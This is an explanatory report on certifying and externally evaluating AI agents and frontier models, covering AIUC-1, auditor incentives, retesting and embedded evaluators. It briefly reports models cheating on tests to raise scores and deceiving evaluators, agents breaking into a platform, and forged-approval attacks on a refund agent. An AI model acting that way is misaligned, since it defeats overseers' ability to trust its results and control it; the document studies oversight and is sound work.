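In October 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how companies protect data. Its involvement would answer a good part of the objection if it gained the power to discipline auditors or overrule AIUC on a certificate, but not if it only lent its name.

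### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a good experiment on the incentives of auditors whose clients choose and pay them. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

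Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had evidently skipped the measurements.

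The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
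| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The engineers usually returned within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants in the same places, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings sat just under it, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

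In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors.

### How far it carries over

The most important shared feature is that the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. Gujarat also shows that professional qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can all be formally in place and still fail. This is a reason to doubt that accreditation alone will keep AI auditors honest.

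The 29% figure doesn't apply to AI certification, for which there is no comparable measurement. It comes from a market in which clients paid less than the cost of an honest audit. AIUC also runs the agent tests itself, so an audit firm couldn't invent those scores. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

The experiment also doesn't show that central payment would be enough. The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and repeat checks together, so they can't separate their effects, although they have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a factory could undermine higher pay with a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

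Audits in Gujarat were also backed by law. A factory that refused one risked closure, whereas a software company that dislikes its assigned AIUC-1 auditor can choose not to get certified. Random assignment would suit notified bodies better, because some developers can't sell in the EU without going through one. It also requires enough competent auditors, and AIUC-1 has only a handful, compared with 42 firms in Gujarat's first year.

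Repeat checks are probably the easiest part for AI schemes to copy. A factory's emissions may change between readings because it burned different fuel, but an evaluator can rerun the same questions on a frozen copy of a model, without a site visit. If a scheme rechecked a random 20% of audits and caught every false report among them, an auditor who filed five false reports would have a 67% chance of being caught, and one who filed ten would have an 89% chance. Audits of company policies would be harder to repeat, since two competent auditors can disagree about whether an incident plan is adequate.

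### Who else could pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives to payment by the audited company. It proposes them for developers of the most advanced models, but the same options exist for ordinary agents, and each has a weakness.

| Who pays | Why it could help | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates a risk | They may ignore harms that their policies don't cover |
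| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't reward a lenient auditor | It needs a budget, and a regulator able to judge auditors |
| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They have to live with the product | Each would prefer that another customer paid |
| An industry-wide levy | Even a small levy could pay for many audits | The industry may control the body that spends it |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because it gives evaluators more reason to be accurate than to please the client. Two of the paper's many contributors, including Dattani, work for AIUC, so its favourable view of insurers isn't entirely impartial. The paper doesn't recommend any payment model, citing the limited evidence on how well they work. Some of that evidence comes from Gujarat and from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study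 by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Developers currently pay for the AIUC-1 certificate, and insurers pay commission on the policies. If insurers bought the tests as well, AIUC would have a client that wanted to hear about problems. This may become more realistic if insurance for AI agents becomes mainstream within a few years, as Kvist told Fortune (2025) it would.

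Under some proposed reforms, the developer would still pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors. A simpler change would be to require the developer to pay the whole fee before anyone knows the result. New York's attorney general obtained a similar commitment from the credit-rating agencies in 2008. An auditor might still hope for repeat business, but it would no longer lose the current fee by refusing certification.

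## Repairs, retests and renewal

A bad finding rarely ends an assessment. The evaluator normally gives the developer time to repair the system and then checks the repair, so a certified product may well have failed part of its assessment at first.

### From finding to repair

Auditors grade nonconformities by severity because an agent that pays money to strangers needs a stronger response than an unsigned document. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, has two classes. A major nonconformity affects whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and a minor one doesn't. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify the repair of every major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the client's plan for repairing it. If the body can't verify the repair of a major nonconformity within six months of the main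 audit, it has to repeat that audit. Product certification is stricter, since the developer must meet the requirements before the body issues anything.

The certifier and the client usually discuss the deadline. The German certifier TÜV NORD (2026) requires its auditors to hold a closing meeting, where they explain each nonconformity in a way the client understands and agree a date for the response. LRQA, another certifier of management systems, agrees with the client after an unfavourable audit when its auditors will return to check whether the repairs worked. AIUC published the July 2026 text of AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, alongside *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. Under the AIUC-1 text, the company should give each finding from adversarial testing an owner and a timeline that reflects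 its severity, but the text doesn't specify a number of days.

A good repair removes both the fault and its cause. Suppose an auditor finds that the refund agent's €200 approval limit appears in the company's policy but not in the agent's configuration. An engineer can add the limit in a few minutes. But if it went missing because engineers can change payment settings without review, it could go missing again in the next update, so the company also needs a review process. A log entry showing a blocked refund is enough to prove that the limit works. Checking the review process takes longer, because the auditor needs to see at least one later change go through it.

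The table shows how this might work for a customer-service agent. The classes are illustrative, since a scheme can define its own.

| Finding | Likely class | Evidence of repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident plan names no owner | Minor | The revised plan | None; the auditor reads the plan |
| The refund limit exists only in the policy | Major | The configuration and a log of a blocked refund | Attempts to exceed the limit |
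| The agent pays when a customer pastes in a forged approval | Major | A description of the change and the developer's own test results | New attacks of the same kind, plus honest refund requests |
| The agent fails in most categories, so the developer replaces its model | Major | A record of the new version and its settings | All the tests of the agent's behaviour |

### How much to retest

A partial retest is cheaper, but rerunning only the failed items can miss a bad repair. A developer can stop fraudulent refunds by making the agent refuse almost every refund, and that agent would pass a retest made up entirely of attacks. The evaluator therefore needs to include some requests from honest customers.

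Chance can also make a fault seem to disappear. If an attack works one time in five, it will fail in a single retest 80% of the time, even if the developer has changed nothing. The tester would have to try it 14 times before the chance of an unfixed attack failing every time dropped below 5%.

A full retest avoids most of these problems but repeats many tests whose results the repair couldn't have changed. AIUC recommends targeted reassessment to banks if they can demonstrate which parts of a system a change didn't affect. This is easy for a corrected incident plan but much harder for a retrained model, because training adjusts numbers throughout the model.

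### Repairing the fault or tuning to the test

A developer that knows which questions its model failed can train it to answer those questions without fixing the underlying weakness. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an engineer with a list of 40 failures and a deadline will naturally work through the list.

Suppose an evaluator sends the refund agent 400 messages containing forged approvals, and 40 of them succeed. The developer adds those 40 messages to a filter, and none succeeds when the evaluator repeats the test. The evaluator then writes 400 new forgeries, and 36 succeed. The failure rate fell from 10% to 9%, a difference that chance could easily produce, although the repeated test suggested a perfect repair.

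A better repair would make the payment system refuse any refund that the order record doesn't support. The wording of the forgery would then matter much less, because the agent couldn't complete the payment even if it treated the message as genuine. If 300 fresh attacks all failed after this change, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind was below 1%.

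Evaluators can prepare for a retest by writing more items than they need and holding some back. They then tell the developer the type of weakness and give a few examples, which should be enough to diagnose it, and retest with the held-back items. Those items should include different kinds of forgery as well as different names and amounts, or a filter tuned to the examples will catch them too.

Hidden test items don't stay hidden for long when the developer hosts the system. The agent has to receive each attack to respond to it, and AIUC-1 requires the developer to log the agent's activity. After one round of testing, the developer may have every test item in its logs, so the evaluator needs new items for each round. NIST avoids most of this problem in its AI Technology Evaluation by running the submitted models on its own hidden data.

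AIUC updates the standard every quarter to take account of new attacks and models, according to Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit*. This helps, but the standard can gain a new category of attack while the test questions in the old categories stay the same. A buyer could ask how many of the questions in the latest test the company had already seen.

### AIUC-1's four steps

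Schellman divides AIUC-1 certification into four steps, which it says take most organisations four to eight weeks:

1. **Gap assessment.** AIUC's team and the company gather policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures, set up the technical environment and look for what is missing.
2. **Repair.** AIUC's team works with the company to fill the gaps, which can mean new policies, different working practices or technical changes.
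3. **Technical testing.** AIUC tests the agent in production against realistic attacks.
4. **Full audit.** The auditor evaluates the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms to the standard.

Companies have another chance to make repairs after step three. Sensiba and Fin both describe companies, before receiving the certificate, fixing weaknesses found in the technical tests.

This order makes sense if the aim is to make agents safer, because a company that learns in week two that its agent leaks customer data can fix the leak. A bare "fail" at the end would be of little help. The buyer also cares mostly about the agent's current state.

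An agent's final test result may not show how much repair it needed. Two agents might both fail 1% of attacks in their last test, even if one failed 1% from the start and the other failed 20% before its developer spent a month on repairs. The second developer may have become much better at security, or may have fixed only what the testers found. The earlier results are a buyer's best clue to which happened. AIUC-1's testing requirements call for records of results and the repairs that followed, so this history should exist, and the buyer can ask whether the audit report includes it.

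A rule that made every early result public would give companies a reason to keep AIUC from testing their weakest features until they had fixed them. Giving the history to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement seems a reasonable compromise.

Apart from the conflict of interest, AIUC's help with repairs is a problem because the advisers work for the organisation that writes the tests, so their advice will tend to address what the tests measure. If the same team advises on every certified agent, the agents may also share blind spots. AIUC warns banks that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and its own scheme is exposed to that risk.

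Certification bodies commonly offer clients some help with preparation. According to LNE's *ISO 42001 certification*, the French national testing laboratory explains the standard's requirements to clients and offers a blank audit, a practice run that lets them correct problems before the real one. LNE finds the discrepancies and the client corrects them, which is less intrusive than what Schellman describes. AIUC also helps clients develop whatever is missing.

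### How long certificates last

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, but Fin says this depends on the agent undergoing technical testing at least every three months. Neither Fin's guide nor the standard's testing requirements give a score below which AIUC would suspend the certificate. The requirements do call for records of repairs and how long they took, so an agent could plausibly do badly in one quarter and keep its certificate while the company fixes it.

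The standard will have changed by the time of renewal a year later, so the assessment will differ from the first one. In early 2026, for example, AIUC retired two requirements, on documenting system changes and on sharing transparency reports, and merged them into others.

LNE's certificate for AI development requires follow-up audits at 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit after three years (LNE, *Certification of processes for AI*). To obtain the certificate, a company first requests a quotation. LNE then studies the company's documents and carries out an initial audit, and a reading committee examines the file before LNE decides whether to grant the certificate (LNE, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*).

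The slower cycle suits LNE's certification because it covers the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain machine-learning systems, and these change less often than a model does. LNE's Delaborde (2023), in *Certification of Processes for AI*, states that the scheme is not meant to certify the AI product itself. Clients can still describe it as if it does. In a testimonial on LNE's website, a manager at the road builder Colas says that certifying "our Infracare solution" helped to reassure potential customers. Those customers could easily assume that LNE had measured how well Infracare works.

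Certificates under the EU AI Act can last longest. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets a maximum of five years for AI covered by the EU's product laws and four years for systems on the Act's main high-risk list. The developer can ask for extensions of the same length, each requiring a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

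| | AIUC-1 | LNE process certificate | EU AI Act certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A particular agent or product | The company's methods for developing and maintaining AI | A particular high-risk system |
| Validity | 12 months | Three years | Up to four or five years |
| Checks in between | Tests at least every three months | Audits at 12 and 24 months | Periodic audits of the quality system, at no fixed interval |
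| If the developer changes the model | The company approves and tests the change; AIUC's next tests follow | LNE can examine how the company handled it at the next audit | The developer tells the notified body before the change |

The EU certificate's four-year term is very long for an AI model, so the certificate depends heavily on developers reporting changes. AIUC-1 relies more on scheduled quarterly tests. These can catch a change that the company never mentioned, though possibly three months late. A reporting rule catches changes before they reach users, but only if the developer is honest and recognises that they matter. A scheme would do best to use both.

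### A new model after four months

Suppose a software company receives an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent on 1 January. AIUC repeats its tests on 1 April, and the agent does well. On 1 May, the company replaces the agent's underlying model with a cheaper one from another supplier, but keeps the product's name, website and badge.

AIUC-1 requires formal internal approval from a named person for certain changes, including the choice of model. Before switching models, the company should test the new version, assess the problems it finds and record who signed off. It has to examine the new supplier's security and data handling as well. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, also requires companies to document, test and approve every model upgrade or replacement before deployment, and to review the supplier's release notes when they move to a newer version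 of an outside model.

AIUC-1's published requirements don't require companies to tell AIUC or the auditor about the new model, although the certification contract might. Such a duty is common in product certification. For example, terms published by Morocco's industry ministry, MCINET, require certified companies to report relevant changes to the certification body without delay. A company certified under AIUC-1 would be wise to report the switch anyway, and to check what it has promised its customers and insurer.

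AIUC's next tests are due by 1 July, so the new model could serve customers for two months before any outsider tests it. At 5,000 conversations a week, that is more than 40,000 conversations. The company can close most of this gap by asking AIUC to bring the tests forward. Not everything needs repeating:

| Part of the assessment | Effect of the new model | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, invented answers and harmful output | Direct | A full set of fresh tests |
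| Use of the refund tool | Direct, because the model decides when to use it | Fresh tests, including attempts to exceed the limit |
| Filters on messages | Possible, if the developer tuned them to the old model's wording | A sample of attacks and honest requests |
| Customer data | Likely, because the supplier has changed | The new contract, and where the supplier processes and keeps data |
| Staff access and incident plans | Usually none | Confirmation that nothing else changed |

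For changes it doesn't name, AIUC-1 suggests approval when they move performance in the company's own tests by about 10%, up or down. This threshold can miss a serious decline. If an agent goes from resisting 98% of attacks to resisting 90%, its score falls by only eight points, but successful attacks become five times as common. A company would do better to base the threshold on changes in the failure rate.

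A refund agent wouldn't need assessment by a notified body, but a face-recognition system for stadium gates might. If so, the system's developer would have to tell the notified body in advance about any planned change of model that could affect compliance with the EU AI Act. Under Annex VII, the notified body would then decide whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. A supplement is valid only as long as the original certificate is.

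The answer depends on whether the change is what the Act calls a "substantial modification", meaning one that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the whole recognition model would probably qualify, because the accuracy figures in the technical file would no longer describe the product. A new version of the same model from the same supplier is harder to classify. IPEX, a platform for exchange between the EU's parliaments, has published a list of guidance on the Act that includes guidelines on applying this rule.

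An LNE process certificate could remain valid after the same switch, even if the new model was slightly worse than the old one, as long as the company had specified, evaluated and approved the new model properly.

A buyer who sees the AIUC-1 badge in June has no way of telling from it that the model has changed. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit. In this case the latest retest, from April, is also out of date. The buyer should ask:

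- Which model version is the agent running today, and which version did AIUC last test?
- Did the system prompt, filters or tools change at the same time?
- What did the company's own tests show for the old and new models, on the same items?
- When will AIUC test the new version, and will the company share the results?
- Will the company give notice before it changes the model again?

If the company can't answer the first question, the answers to the others won't be worth much.

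### Why a result may not carry over

A new model differs from the old one throughout, even if the supplier describes the update as minor, whereas a programmer can often change one function in ordinary software and show that the rest of the code is identical. The developer may also have spent months adjusting the system prompt to suit the old model. Given the instruction "never discuss refunds above €200", the old model might have passed the case to a colleague, while the new one refuses to discuss the order at all.

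A new model can have the same score as the old one but different weaknesses. Suppose 20 of the same 1,000 attacks work on each model, but only five work on both. The pass rate is still 98%, yet 15 attacks that failed against the old model work on the new one. If the company had set up extra monitoring for the old weaknesses, it would now be monitoring mostly for the wrong attacks. The evaluator can find these changes by comparing the models' results item by item, which takes almost no extra work once both sets of answers exist.

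Old test results are more likely to hold for safeguards outside the model than for the model's own behaviour. Fieldguide, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate itself, argues that customers can learn very little from a year-old pass about the system they are using today. That is fair for the model's behaviour but too pessimistic for the safeguards around it. A payment system that blocks refunds above €200 will block them whichever model makes the request, as long as nobody has changed the limit or given the agent another way to pay. Companies that expect frequent model changes therefore have a practical reason to put their most important safeguards outside the model.

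## Outside testing before a frontier model is released

A certification body works from a published standard and usually tests a product already on sale. Evaluators of frontier models usually have no such standard. They test the model before its release, under a contract negotiated for the occasion, while the developer prepares for a launch date. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

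There is usually no pass mark either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is hard to fix because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and developers don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. A certifier can fail a refund agent for breaking a written rule. But if a frontier model solves 15% of a set of hard hacking tasks, the evaluator has no agreed figure to compare that with, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

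OpenAI lets outside teams apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions. For GPT-5, these teams examined long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and hacking. Open-ended testing can find problems that a fixed standard would miss, but it makes models tested by different teams hard to compare.

### From contract to publication

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in five weeks and hires an evaluator to test how well the model can break into computer systems. They first have to agree which versions the evaluator will test, what it can see, what it may publish and how long the developer has to comment. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers some of these terms and requires evaluators who follow it to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

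Evaluators often begin with an early version because the developer hasn't finished the model. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Early access gives evaluators more time, but the results may not apply to the released model.

In the hacking example, the evaluator gives the early version 200 tasks over three weeks, and it solves 30, or 15%. The launch candidate arrives with four days left, which is enough for 60 tasks. It solves 13, or 22%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could be no better at hacking than the early version, or twice as good. The evaluator could learn more by spending the four days on tasks that the early version narrowly failed, since an improvement would probably appear there first, but it couldn't then report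 the result as an overall success rate.

The developer normally sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For example, the developer should be able to point out that the evaluator ran the model with a tool switched off by mistake, but should not use the review to get "solved 13 tasks" changed to "showed limited ability". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions.

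The three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In an earlier review, METR had a more substantial exchange with Anthropic, which gave it non-public material to check an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That criticism is about the evidence and doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

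METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews in May, each with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two. It also promised to write another update if changes in Anthropic's final text affected its opinion. Publishing both versions is a good safeguard because readers can see what changed after the developer responded.

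Evaluators sometimes publish their results on or after the day a model is released. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations with their dates. The GPT-4.5 evaluation is dated 27 February 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and the Claude 3.7 evaluation is dated 4 April, more than five weeks after that model's release. METR tested two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, so it didn't need permission to publish but had no early access.

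### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act, sets out what frontier evaluators should receive. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations in that part.

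Appendix 3.4 applies to every team that carries out the required evaluations, including the developer's own. The developer must provide:

- adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests
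- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that the team can find bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This period has to cover designing the tests, running them and analysing the results, but it doesn't include negotiating the contract or waiting for the developer's comments. Since the figure is an example, a developer could defend a shorter period for repeating a familiar test, but a new method might need much longer.

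Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the internal team. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they need. The developer must give them the same kinds of access, time and resources as the internal team, subject to security rules. The developer may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without express permission. This rule addresses a weakness in AIUC-1, where the developer's own logs may hold every test item after one round.

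The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on lightweight tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to expect materially more risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify. The developer makes this comparison itself, so an error in its tests could exempt the model from the outside testing that might have caught the error.

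The second exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any it identifies. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the call and a 20-day evaluation run one after the other, they take eight weeks, so starting the search a month before launch is too late. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it uses its own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

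### Fees and independence

Under the Code, an independent external evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. This doesn't rule out a fee. A large testing company that earns 1% of its income from one developer can afford to lose that client, but a start-up that earns 60% that way probably can't. The definition doesn't set a percentage at which fees become financial dependence.

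Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% for the share of a firm's annual fees that comes from one client. That would be hard to meet in such a small market. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. If the Code covers only 5 to 15 companies, a specialist firm might have to work for most of them. Taking grants or earning money elsewhere would be easier.

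Some evaluators refuse fees. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment for its current work at OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Free computing for the test itself can hardly make an evaluator dependent under the Code, because the Code requires developers to provide it. It is less clear whether the free access and usage make METR dependent, because METR also uses them for research and engineering.

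An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see anything confidential. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent in any useful sense. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

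METR's criticism of the February Risk Report is some evidence against the first objection, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have published it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A notified body can refuse a certificate that a developer needs to sell its product, but METR can only publish its disagreement and hope somebody acts on it.

### Four levels of assurance

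Outside testing can mean a few weeks of sending a model questions or several years of observing how the company trains it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a result deserves. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
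|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning and the option to switch off some filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
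| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, safety documents, samples of training records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
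| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The first two levels differ mostly in how much the evaluator relies on the company's own account. At AAL-1, evaluators largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they are examining is the one in use, and ask staff how decisions really get made. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

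The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This does not establish that the model can't help with cyberattacks. Three weeks is 15 business days, five fewer than in the Code's example.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year, with some investment in methods and protecting trade secrets. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. At AAL-3, someone other than the company being examined would have to provide the funding.

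A 20-business-day AAL-1 engagement costing $300,000 would work out at $15,000 a day. That is plausible for a team of specialists, and several times the total in the worked BSI example. Evaluators who refuse fees still have to pay their staff, so their donors subsidise the developer's safety testing. This limits how many models the evaluators can examine, and a developer that isn't paying can't easily ask for a larger team.

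### Time and access in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, became the best-known case of rushed testing. METR said it had limited time to evaluate the model and that longer evaluations usually produce fuller results, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The Financial Times had reported that some testers got less than a week to check an upcoming major release. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

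Even in that short time, METR found that o3 had a "high propensity" to cheat on tests in sophisticated ways to raise its score, although this plainly went against what users and OpenAI wanted. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, also found deception in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. A short test can therefore give convincing evidence of a problem, but much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model that behaves well for a week may only have faced the obvious tests.

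METR's 2026 review of the safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 was instead based mainly on Anthropic's written argument, supported by confidential documents. METR published its verdict three months after the month in the report's title. It took no fee for either job. A company can get a careful review of its safety case without delaying a launch, but users may have the model for months before they see the result.

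METR also examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It studied the risk of these agents operating outside their developers' control, which can arise before a model goes on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March for the four companies. That is 29 days, about the same as the Code's 20 business days.

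### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research thinks testing the final version shortly before release is the wrong approach, however many days the evaluator gets. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before launch, and that they also depend on things a test of the model can't show, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Its example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place.

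In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic started in October with six people from METR. The team has company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

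OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their access is narrower:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
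| Access | Employee-like | Selected models and training versions, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Main limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | The same kind of redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

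Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

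Apollo's part of the pilot partly supplies the checkable claims that Cotra found missing. Apollo will assess four statements, one of which is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that statement, but proving it is much harder because evidence of an attempt might be in records that Apollo doesn't see.

The rules on employee conversations could matter as much as access to the models. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

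METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how redaction works in practice. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed one section under an older agreement, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

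METR disclosed in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but meant that the public could see less of the evidence behind it.

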